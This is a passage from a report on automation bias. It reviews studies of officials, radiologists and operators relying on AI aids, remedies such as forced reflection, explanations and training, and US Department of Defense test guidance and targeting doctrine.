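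The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence, because the study did not train one group of cadets and compare it with another. Horowitz told the publication that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Cadets may also differ from the officers who will use these systems first. In Lushenko's surveys, trainee officers trusted military AI more than senior officers did.

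### Overconfidence among security officials

Senior officials may be no better than the public at judging how much they know. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO members and partner countries. Most were studying at colleges that officers normally attend on reaching the rank of colonel. The officials estimated the chance that statements about world affairs were true, for example that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

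When the officials put the chance that a statement was true at 90%, it was true only 57% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online who took one of the same surveys.

Friedman scored each official by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. An official who said 90% would score 0.01 if the statement was true and 0.81 if it was false, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% did worse than 0.25. The officials had some knowledge, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence outweighed its benefit.

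The study suggests how these officials might misuse an AI aid, although it didn't involve AI and so can't show how they would use one. Suppose an intelligence officer is 90% sure that vehicles at an airfield are preparing for an attack, and an aid that is right 80% of the time disagrees. If the officer's 90% were accurate and the aid's mistakes were unrelated to his, he should still be 69% sure and would be right to keep his view. But if judgments like his are right only 57% of the time, the chance that he is right falls to about 25% once the aid disagrees, and he should change his mind. Overconfidence in his first judgment could therefore lead him to reject the advice wrongly, even if he weighed it perfectly.

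The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they saw. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to pairs like this should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. This tendency might make people more likely to accept an aid's suggestion when it names only one possibility, which would counteract their overconfidence in their own views, but the study didn't test this.

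Friedman also gave randomly chosen officials information about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They spent about two minutes reading it, and then averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. About 91% of the improvement came from giving less extreme probabilities, so the officials had mostly become more cautious rather than better at telling true statements from false ones. They still did worse than someone who answered 50% every time. Each person took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

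Officials take these surveys quickly, and they would put more work into a real assessment. The size of the gap also depends on which statements the researcher chooses, since people look more overconfident when many of the answers are surprising. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a long career cures overconfidence. Officials rarely find out how often they are right when they say they are 90% sure, so they have little chance to correct themselves.

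### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

Medicine offers better comparisons of novices and experts, because junior and senior doctors do the same task with the same tool. In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*) had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

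*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The table's last column is calculated from these figures for a set of 40 mammograms with 12 wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
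| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

When the suggestion was wrong, experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time. The inexperienced ones were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, which in practice would mean needless tests for healthy women.

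The experiment involved a lot of under-reliance, as well as the over-reliance that people usually cite it for. The suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 cases, so a radiologist who always accepted them would have got 70% right. The inexperienced and moderately experienced groups did worse than that, because they chose a different category for about a fifth of the mammograms with correct suggestions. Only the very experienced group did about as well as the suggestions alone.

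The drop from about 80% to 20% also overstates the harm from wrong advice. Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the study did not measure how accurate they were without one. If, for example, an inexperienced radiologist would have got 60% right alone, correct suggestions raised her accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that the study measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product.

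#### A comparison with unaided reading

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with a commercial AI and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised a false alarm on half of the scans.

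The three least experienced readers had less than a year's experience working on the brain and its blood vessels. At the places where the AI raised false alarms, they were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgments when reading alone, but in only 7 with the AI. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 9 of the 30 judgments when reading alone and in 21 with the AI. The three most experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgments, both with and without the AI. The three in between became slightly less certain with the AI, but that change could have been due to chance.

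The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI, whereas the more experienced readers already found nearly all of them alone. The results therefore don't justify keeping AI from junior doctors, but a hospital would have to weigh the aneurysms they would otherwise miss against the additional scans. The researchers did not test whether the AI falsely reassures readers when it misses an aneurysm.

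Some of junior doctors' additional caution may be appropriate. Suppose an AI mark makes an aneurysm 50% likely, and a senior and a junior doctor both look at the image and see nothing wrong. If the senior doctor's reading is strong evidence and divides the odds of an aneurysm by 20, her estimate falls to about 5%. If the junior doctor's reading is weaker evidence and divides the odds by 3, his estimate falls only to 25%. He should then order another scan, but she perhaps shouldn't.

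Even experienced operators can have reasons to follow a false alarm. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm.

#### Conflicting and partial evidence

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, found no significant difference in errors between radiologists with more and less experience, either of AI tools or of mammography, though a pilot study could easily miss a real difference. The steadiness of the senior doctors in Kim and colleagues' study could also be partly due to who happened to take part, since each group had only three readers.

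Two studies suggest that AI can influence residents, who are doctors still training as specialists, in ways that their classification of an image does not show. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that when the AI's estimate was wrong but the resident still put the image in the right category, the resident changed the plan for the patient to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. A test that recorded only the category would have counted these cases as successes. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents kept their category after seeing the AI's output but changed how confident they were, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Neither study shows that senior doctors would behave differently.

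### Fighter pilots and a faulty drone

An operator who supervises several machines has to judge whether one machine's mistakes are a reason to distrust the others. In laboratory studies, one unreliable component can lower people's trust in the rest, which researchers call the pull-down effect. This loss of trust may be reasonable if the machines run the same software, because they may all have the same fault, but it is wasteful if the problem is a broken sensor on one machine.

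*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues. Thirteen current and retired fighter pilots flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator. On each mission, they monitored four drones for errors and chose one to carry out a strike. In four of the missions, one drone was faulty.

The faulty drone did not significantly reduce pilots' trust in the others, although it increased the pilots' mental workload. Lyons had expected that different names and capabilities might help pilots judge the drones separately, but they made no clear difference.

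The result suggests that experienced pilots can judge each machine separately. But with only thirteen pilots, the study could have missed a moderate pull-down effect. It also had no novices for comparison, so flying experience may not explain the result. The pilots' job was to look for errors in individual drones, which would encourage anyone to judge them separately. Lyons warned against relying on a single small study.

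### Practice with an imperfect aid

Operators can become familiar with a tool without becoming more expert at the task or learning anything about AI. Schuler and Yang studied this over 100 short trials in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*. Their 41 university students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while an aid reported whether four photographs contained a person, whom they had to treat as a threat. The students could check the photographs themselves, but they couldn't see the circle while doing so. The aid was right in 80 of the 100 trials. It was right 70% of the time when it raised an alert and 84% of the time when it didn't. The students didn't know these figures but got feedback after every trial.

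As the students gained practice, they checked the photographs less. In the first 25 trials, they reported a threat without looking at them after 29% of alerts. By the last 25 trials, this had risen to 54%. The share of silences they accepted without looking rose from 44% to 65%.

This change was sensible, because their scores for finding threats stayed about the same while their scores for steering the circle rose by almost 30%. They had learned that checking the photographs lost them more points elsewhere than it earned. A real operator might make the same change when it is less sensible, because the experiment's scoring made a missed threat no worse than a false report.

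Individual students varied widely around these averages. By the end, about 15 of the 41 almost always acted on alerts without looking at the photographs, and about as many almost never did. Schuler and Yang call the second group's behaviour "extreme disuse", but their measure counts looking at the photographs before responding as disuse, so a student who carefully checked every alert would be in the same category as one who ignored them all.

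People with the same amount of practice can end up with opposite habits. About three-quarters of the students were at one extreme or the other, so a trainer who saw only the average of 54% might wrongly think that the group had settled on moderate trust in an aid whose alerts are right 70% of the time. The students also saw a threat in almost a third of the trials and learned at once whether they had been right, advantages that few operators have.

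### Losing skill at the task

As operators gain experience with a tool, they may lose the skill they need to check it. Patriot officers became worse at tracking aircraft after years of training that focused on missiles.

A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues raised the same worry about doctors. Experienced doctors had begun using AI to help them spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, but still did some examinations without it. In those examinations, they detected adenomas less often than they had before they started using AI.

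This is consistent with a loss of skill, but the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the patients or the workload may have changed between them. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention on days without the AI because they were used to it pointing things out. A hospital could address inattention with reminders, but restoring a lost skill would take practice.

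Even a real loss of skill doesn't necessarily make patients worse off. Suppose a doctor finds 80 of every 100 growths on her own and 90 with an aid. After two years of using the aid, she finds only 70 without it but still 90 with it. If the aid is available for 95% of her examinations, she will find about 89 of every 100 growths overall, compared with 80 before she had the aid. The benefit would disappear only if she worked without the aid at least half the time.

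That calculation assumes she still finds 90 growths with the aid. If the aid misses some of those 90 and she spots them herself, her reduced skill will lower that figure too. The hospital would find the loss hard to notice, because it would appear only in growths that both she and the aid missed.

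## What training, explanations and interface design change

Hospitals and armed forces can try to improve how operators use an aid by training them, explaining the advice or redesigning the screen. A good remedy makes operators accept wrong advice less often without making them accept correct advice less often. Many studies measure only how often operators accept wrong advice.

Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an operator accepts 72 of its correct recommendations and 16 of its 20 mistakes. Her hospital tries two remedies:

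| | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| Remedy that helps her spot mistakes | 72 | 8 | 84 |
| Remedy that makes her sceptical of everything | 36 | 8 | 48 |

Both remedies halve the number of mistakes she accepts. But in the last row she also rejects half of the good advice she used to take, and she would do about as well by tossing a coin. In a study that counted only accepted mistakes, the two remedies would look equally good.

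Interventions can lead people to follow more or less advice overall without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants followed 67.8% of its correct advice with the plainest display and 77.4% with the richest, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The richer display led to more good decisions because most of the advice was correct. If the AI had been right only half the time, the two changes would almost have cancelled out.

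### Forced reflection

People may accept an AI tool's mistakes because they don't think hard enough about each recommendation. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick decision and push the person to reason about it. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test of the idea with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the simple designs, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

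| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimate) | | 72% | 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The 49% comes from participants who answered the same questions without an AI. The estimates are rough calculations from the other rows, because the paper does not report results for correct advice separately.

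Forced reflection clearly reduced the acceptance of wrong advice and, if the estimates are right, did so without making people equally sceptical of all advice. Yet overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small drop in accuracy when it was right offset most of a much larger improvement when it was wrong. Participants would have got 75% right by always following the AI. When the AI was wrong, even participants who had to reflect did much worse than people with no AI.

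The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, participants accepted wrong advice less often, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

People tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most against wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forced reflection mainly benefited people who enjoy mental effort, but this is uncertain. When the AI was wrong, accuracy in picking the ingredient improved by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy mental effort and from 9% to 26% for everyone else. A clearer difference appeared only on the full task, where few people in either group got the answer right.

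Later evidence is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive results. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Someone who stops to think can usually find the ingredient in a meal that has far more carbohydrate than the others. Predicting violence is much harder, and extra thought may not show whether the AI is wrong.

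### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking operators to commit to an answer before seeing the aid's protects them from anchoring on it, but may anchor them on their own. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. Some of these experiments tested the order directly. In experiments by Agudo and colleagues on judging a defendant's guilt, people who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

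Cabitza and colleagues found a more mixed result with radiologists and cardiologists. Showing doctors the AI's advice before they decided improved diagnostic accuracy, but also made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who decided first sometimes stuck to their original diagnosis when the AI disagreed, and sometimes trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them.

Whether doctors should decide before seeing the software's output therefore depends on which error is more common and more harmful. If junior doctors miss many aneurysms that the software finds, making them commit to "no aneurysm" first could do more harm than good. Deciding first makes more sense if the software often raises false alarms and the doctors are good at recognising healthy vessels.

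How long people have to decide also matters. In a study by Cao and colleagues that Romeo and Conti describe, people who had longer to look at a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion trusted their own judgement more. Those who had less time to decide afterwards were more strongly anchored by the suggestion. A hospital may therefore get little benefit from asking for a first opinion if it allows only five seconds to reconsider.

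### Showing confidence case by case

An aid that shows a confidence level for each recommendation gives operators a reason to rely on it more in some cases than in others. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, and an operator working alone is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. The aid marks 80 cases as "sure" and gets 78 of them right, and marks the other 20 as "unsure" and gets 12 right. If the operator follows the aid on the first 80 and uses her own judgement on the rest, she can expect 94 right decisions, 4 more than if she always followed the aid.

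The display helps only if recommendations marked "sure" are correct more often than the others. If the aid were right 90% of the time in both groups, she would make 88 right decisions with the same strategy, fewer than if she had ignored the marks. A hospital should check how often "sure" recommendations are correct before it shows them to anyone.

Even a good indication of the AI's confidence doesn't guarantee that people will use its advice well. Buçinca and colleagues tested a simple design that showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, and it did no better than an explanation alone. The wording may matter too. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on how the AI expressed uncertainty.

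In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people changed their judgements too little in response to the AI's predictions, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. People under-reacted more because they were overconfident in their own judgement than because they had too little confidence in the AI, so praising the AI would not address the main cause of the under-reaction.

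Their solution is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its full prediction. This saves human effort for the cases where it is most useful. But the AI is then making the confident decisions rather than supporting them, and no person checks those decisions for mistakes. Many people would accept that for fact-checking but not for an air strike.

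### When explanations help

An explanation can help an operator check a recommendation, or it can just make the recommendation more persuasive. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues treat the choice to check as a trade-off between effort and benefit. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze.

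A prescribing aid could meet this condition by displaying the latest kidney result beside a warning that a dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can see in seconds whether the result is six months old or belongs to another patient. A paragraph about the aid's general method would take longer to read and contain nothing about this patient.

Romeo and Conti's review describes many explanations that didn't help people detect the AI's mistakes. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues studied 92 radiologists and found that heatmaps of the areas the AI had flagged as suspicious improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. Very simple explanations misled people in one study, and complicated ones overloaded them in another. Offering several kinds of explanation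 didn't help either.

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias and that designers should encourage people to check the AI's advice. But their evidence is better on when people accept wrong advice than on when they reject good advice, because they selected studies of automation bias or over-reliance. The most common measure in those studies was agreement with wrong recommendations, so an intervention that made people reject all advice could score well.

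One difficulty with explanations is that people look at the wrong features. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. Signs that the AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently predicted correct answers well, but the teams relied more on surface features such as quotations, which a fluent chatbot can easily supply for a wrong answer.

Links to sources look more promising than explanations alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes a study in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The source data in the Israeli targeting experiment may have worked in the same way, though approval rates can't show this.

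### Alternatives and counter-evidence

Most aids present one answer and, at best, reasons for it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that even forcing people to reflect doesn't change this, because they think harder about the machine's recommendation without learning much about the other options. The paper proposes that aids instead help people test their own hypotheses. An aid would then help a doctor choosing between three diagnoses to weigh the evidence for all three.

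Showing two possible answers is a modest step in that direction. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, and some saw its two best candidate answers. Seeing both answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points over the baseline where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the estimated gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

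"Over-reliance", the paper's term for this asymmetry, seems too harsh, since the display helped a great deal when the AI was correct and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Averaged over all 122 questions, the estimates imply a gain of about 10 points, so the display can be worth using even though it doesn't help equally in both situations.

A second AI could also supply an alternative, but people treat agreement between AIs as proof. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams switched to the correct answer 82% of the time when two AIs both gave it. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one was right. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned correct answers in more than 10% of cases, compared with 1.7% overall. Two systems trained on similar data may make the same mistake, so their agreement can be much weaker evidence than it appears.

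### Training with failures and with more evidence

The best result for training still comes from the space-capsule experiment, in which seeing the aid fail early made students keep checking it. But an early failure can also discourage people from using a useful aid. Nourani and colleagues, whose study Romeo and Conti review, found that people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

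A trainer should therefore show operators which cases the tool gets wrong and how to recognise them, and include cases where the tool is right and operators are likely to be wrong. A general warning that "AI makes mistakes" does not help operators identify which recommendations to doubt, but it can prompt them to check. When Kupfer and colleagues told participants selecting job candidates about possible errors in an AI's recommendations, the participants checked more thoroughly. Friedman's two-minute training mostly made officials more cautious, which shows the limit of general warnings.

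When Tatasciore and Loft tested 160 students on managing uncrewed vehicles, feedback about the students' own reliance on the decision aid did not help them. Knowing that they follow an aid too often does little for operators who cannot tell which of its recommendations are wrong.

#### Practice on a ship-tracking task

Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, tried to teach good habits by making people practise them. Participants gathered evidence about the movements of ships with a machine-learning aid. At first they had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid. Later they could choose how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid.

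Once participants were free to choose, they gathered less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required, but they still performed better than on trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues see this as a promising way to train operators who want to keep their freedom of choice. But the comparison with unaided trials can't separate the effect of the training from that of the aid itself. For that, researchers would need a group that could use the aid freely without having had the training.

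Stopping earlier may also have been partly sensible. Patton et al. (2023) describe how people in such tasks keep gathering evidence until the current option seems good enough, or better than what they expect to find by continuing. If another minute of watching a ship rarely changes the answer, an operator with ten other ships to track should move on. But Patton and colleagues think operators usually stop too soon, and their results suggest that required practice only partly changes this.

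#### How long the gains last

These trials show gains only within a single session. After an early failure, the students in the space capsule kept checking until the experiment ended. Buçinca and colleagues' participants finished in about 15 minutes, and each of Friedman's officials took one survey. Patton and colleagues call short exposure to good strategies a feasible form of training, but their abstract mentions no later test of whether the habits lasted.

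The effects of these remedies could easily change with use. A 30-second wait may make operators think the first few times, but by the second month they may use it to check email. Practice could also make checking faster and less tiresome, which would increase the benefit. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers recommendations for experiments on long-term use. An organisation that adopts a remedy whose long-term effects haven't been studied should plan to measure them itself, perhaps through drills after the tool is in service.

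### Accountability

Holding people accountable for their decisions might give them a reason to check a tool's advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer commission and omission errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy. Accountability for a separate tracking task did not reduce these errors, apparently because people put their effort into whatever they expect to answer for.

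Kupfer and colleagues, by contrast, found that emphasising responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly people checked an AI's recommendations about job candidates. With 93 participants, they could have missed a modest effect. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks support as a remedy. That is too strong if Skitka and colleagues' results count, but accountability is clearly not dependable.

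Neither experiment compared accountability for the outcome with accountability for the process. The difference matters because a careful decision can turn out badly. A radiologist who expects blame for every missed tumour may recall nearly every patient. If her department instead judges her on whether she compared the image with last year's, she can meet that standard without becoming too cautious.

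People judged on their process may still perform the required steps without thinking. In the capsule experiment, some students opened every necessary reading and still missed the error. A department that audited only clicks would have praised them. It would do better to ask people what the evidence showed, including those who rejected the advice.

### The case for deliberate friction

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that decision-support tools for high-stakes work should restore some of the effort that software designers usually try to remove. They distinguish weak automation bias, in which an operator doesn't consult evidence that contradicts the tool, from a strong form, in which she knows of the evidence and defers to the tool anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence but find the strong form more troubling, because the operator is there to judge the case at hand and has instead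 trusted the tool's record.

Researchers have proposed two kinds of friction. A "reflection machine" presents questions before the operator can proceed, such as whether another diagnosis would fit or what is unusual about this patient. A "defeater" displays a reason to doubt the recommendation. For example, if the software recommends diagnosis A, it might also show the blood results that point to diagnosis B.

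Jovchevski and colleagues accept that an operator may follow the tool in the end, provided she has weighed the reasons herself. One objection is that the tool's track record is good evidence, so an operator who is less accurate than the tool will often be correct to defer even when her own reading disagrees. But their requirement is mainly about what operators owe to the people their decisions affect, and it could hold even if the extra reflection did not improve accuracy.

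It needs more evidence as a claim about preventing errors. Jovchevski and colleagues report no new experiment, and the strong form seems to have been rare in the capsule study. Defeaters might still have helped the students who looked without noticing, because "Nitrogen flow is far below normal" is harder to overlook than a number on a dial.

Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that friction can fail in other ways. Operators may answer the questions by rote, or ignore the warnings if there are too many. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions to keep operators engaged, but these take still more time.

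Lack of time is the hardest objection to answer in combat and emergency care. A 30-second wait would have taken half of the minute the Patriot crew had in 2003. It might well have saved the Tornado, but if the target had been a real missile, the same delay could have killed the Patriot crew. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that reflection needs some time to spare, and suggest doing it earlier in an operation where possible. An air-defence unit, for example, could question the classification criteria before switching on the battery.

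In a hospital, designers can limit the time lost to pauses by interrupting only some decisions. A 30-second pause on each of 200 alerts in a shift would take 100 minutes, while pausing on one alert in ten would take 10 minutes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing reflection only where it is likely to improve the decision. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in treating a life-threatening reaction to infection, proposes training clinicians to pause when the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition. That would spare most patients a delay, but a clinician who looks at the readings without taking them in won't notice the conflict, and so won't pause unless the software can detect it.

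## What current rules and test guidance require

Pauses, drills and better training take time and money, so organisations are more likely to adopt them if a rule requires it. Several official texts now mention automation bias. Most are only advice, and none sets a limit on how many wrong recommendations operators may accept.

### The Pentagon's thirteen concepts

The most detailed guidance on testing operators comes from the US Department of Defense. In April 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published a framework for testing human systems integration, the engineering discipline that fits a system to the people who use it. The department presents the framework as a list of things to consider in a test strategy, so programmes don't have to follow it. The framework was still on the department's AI website in July 2026.

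The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises the framework's thirteen concepts and what testers should do about each.

| Concept | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| Mental models | Find out how operators think the system works and whether they can predict its behaviour |
| Boundary awareness | Check whether operators know the system's limits |
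| Situational awareness | Measure what operators know about their surroundings without relying only on their own ratings |
| Objectivity of information | Compare the accuracy and uncertainty of the information with what operators need |
| Utility of information | Test whether the information helps operators complete their tasks |
| Interpretability of information | Measure whether operators understand it, including during sudden bursts of work |
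| Explainable AI | Measure how explanations affect decisions and the mission |
| Trust and reliance | Measure trust in different conditions and compare it with the system's performance |
| Emergence | Run exercises in which people and machines can act freely, and follow up unexpected behaviour |
| Workload | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions |
| Function allocation | Make the programme state which tasks belong to the person and which to the machine |
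| Usability | Test the parts during development and the whole system in operational tests |
| Training quality | Assess training on representative operators |

Automation bias is not on the list, but it would come under trust and reliance. The framework suggests combining behavioural tests, surveys and interviews to measure the concepts, which is sensible because each method can reveal something the others miss. In the space-capsule experiment, for example, the experimenters had to question students to find out which ones had looked at the readings without taking them in.

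The office noted that several concepts needed new questionnaires and that there was not yet a ready-made way to measure explainability or emergence. The guidebook also advises testers not to commit to measuring situational awareness beyond self-report unless they have adequate resources. This is realistic, but a programme short of money could end up asking operators to rate their own awareness, which is a poor way to identify those who have missed something.

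For training quality, the guidebook warns against using engineers, contractors or "golden" crews (hand-picked crews unusually good with the system). The warning matters just as much for a test of automation bias, because very experienced radiologists coped best with wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment. A hospital that tested only its senior staff would probably underestimate the bias among its staff as a whole. US law also gives a reason to avoid golden crews, because it defines operational testing in terms of use in combat by "typical military users".

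The guidance on trust is less satisfactory. The guidebook defines trust as calibrated when an operator's reliance on the system matches the system's performance. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two operators each follow it 80 times. The first follows all its correct recommendations and none of its mistakes, so she makes no errors. The second follows it at random and makes about 32 wrong decisions, accepting about 16 mistakes and rejecting about 16 correct recommendations. Reliance matches performance for both operators. Comparing reliance with performance in different conditions, as the guidebook recommends, would help only if the aid's accuracy varied with those conditions. Testers also need to know which recommendations each operator followed.

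### Testing people and machines as a team

The guidebook, published in February 2025, is non-binding guidance on developmental testing, which helps engineers find problems while they are still designing a system. Operational testing comes later and examines how well the system works in realistic missions.

Its section on human-machine teaming lists automation bias and algorithm aversion among the things testers can measure in people, along with trust, trust calibration, stress and workload. But it gives no formula or pass mark for either bias and describes the metrics for human-machine teams as "still evolving".

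The guidebook also says that testers need to know whether the team made its decision for valid reasons, as well as whether the outcome was good. A missile crew that holds fire because nobody noticed the alert may save a friendly aircraft, but it has not shown good judgement. The guidebook therefore recommends recording where operators focus their attention. This would identify people who never look at the contrary evidence, but not those who look at it without noticing.

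Some problems start before anyone uses the system. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose developers earn more for catching every attack. They will tend to build one that gives many false alarms, perhaps so many that troops can't use it. Testers should therefore find out what the contractor is trying to maximise. Before a design is chosen, while changes are still cheap, they can also examine how people are meant to use the system.

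The guidebook also recommends evaluating operators after the system enters service, because people often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks. These evaluations would help fill a gap in the research, since most experiments on automation bias last no more than a few hours.

The guidebook does not focus on rule-based systems, which it treats as ordinary software. This makes sense for testing the code but not for testing operators, who can over-rely on written rules as easily as on a neural network. The criteria that misclassified the Tornado in 2003 appear to have been rules of this kind.

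A second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), came out that September. It is "not a directive", and it excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it covers a drone that chooses its own route but not software that recommends targets to a staff officer. Even for autonomous systems, it describes the department's models and measures of human-machine teaming as not yet comprehensive or mature.

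### Directive 3000.09 and the new targeting doctrine

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is binding within the department. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version also requires realistic testing, adequate training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

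These requirements are useful, but they don't specify how well an operator must judge. The directive does not define "appropriate" numerically, and an operator who approves every recommendation after a glance has arguably still exercised some judgement. Hawley complained that officials declared "positive human control" of Patriot achieved when someone was merely sitting at the console, and the same complaint could apply here. The directive applies to weapon systems, so a tool that proposes targets but is not part of a weapon may fall outside it, even if officers approve nearly everything it proposes.

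The policy may already have changed. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. That period ended in September, so a programme planning a test should check which version applies. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that month that the president had told the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

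NDTV also reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revised US doctrine on choosing targets. The doctrine includes an instruction to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". This treats human oversight as the remedy for over-reliance, but in most experiments on automation bias a person was already overseeing the software and still accepted its mistakes.

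The doctrine also describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. The operator would then have to notice a mistake and intervene, as in Patriot's automatic mode, and an operator who did nothing would in effect accept the machine's decision. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible whatever tools they use, but a warning about over-reliance is hard to enforce without a way to measure over-reliance.

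### Fewer people to oversee the tests

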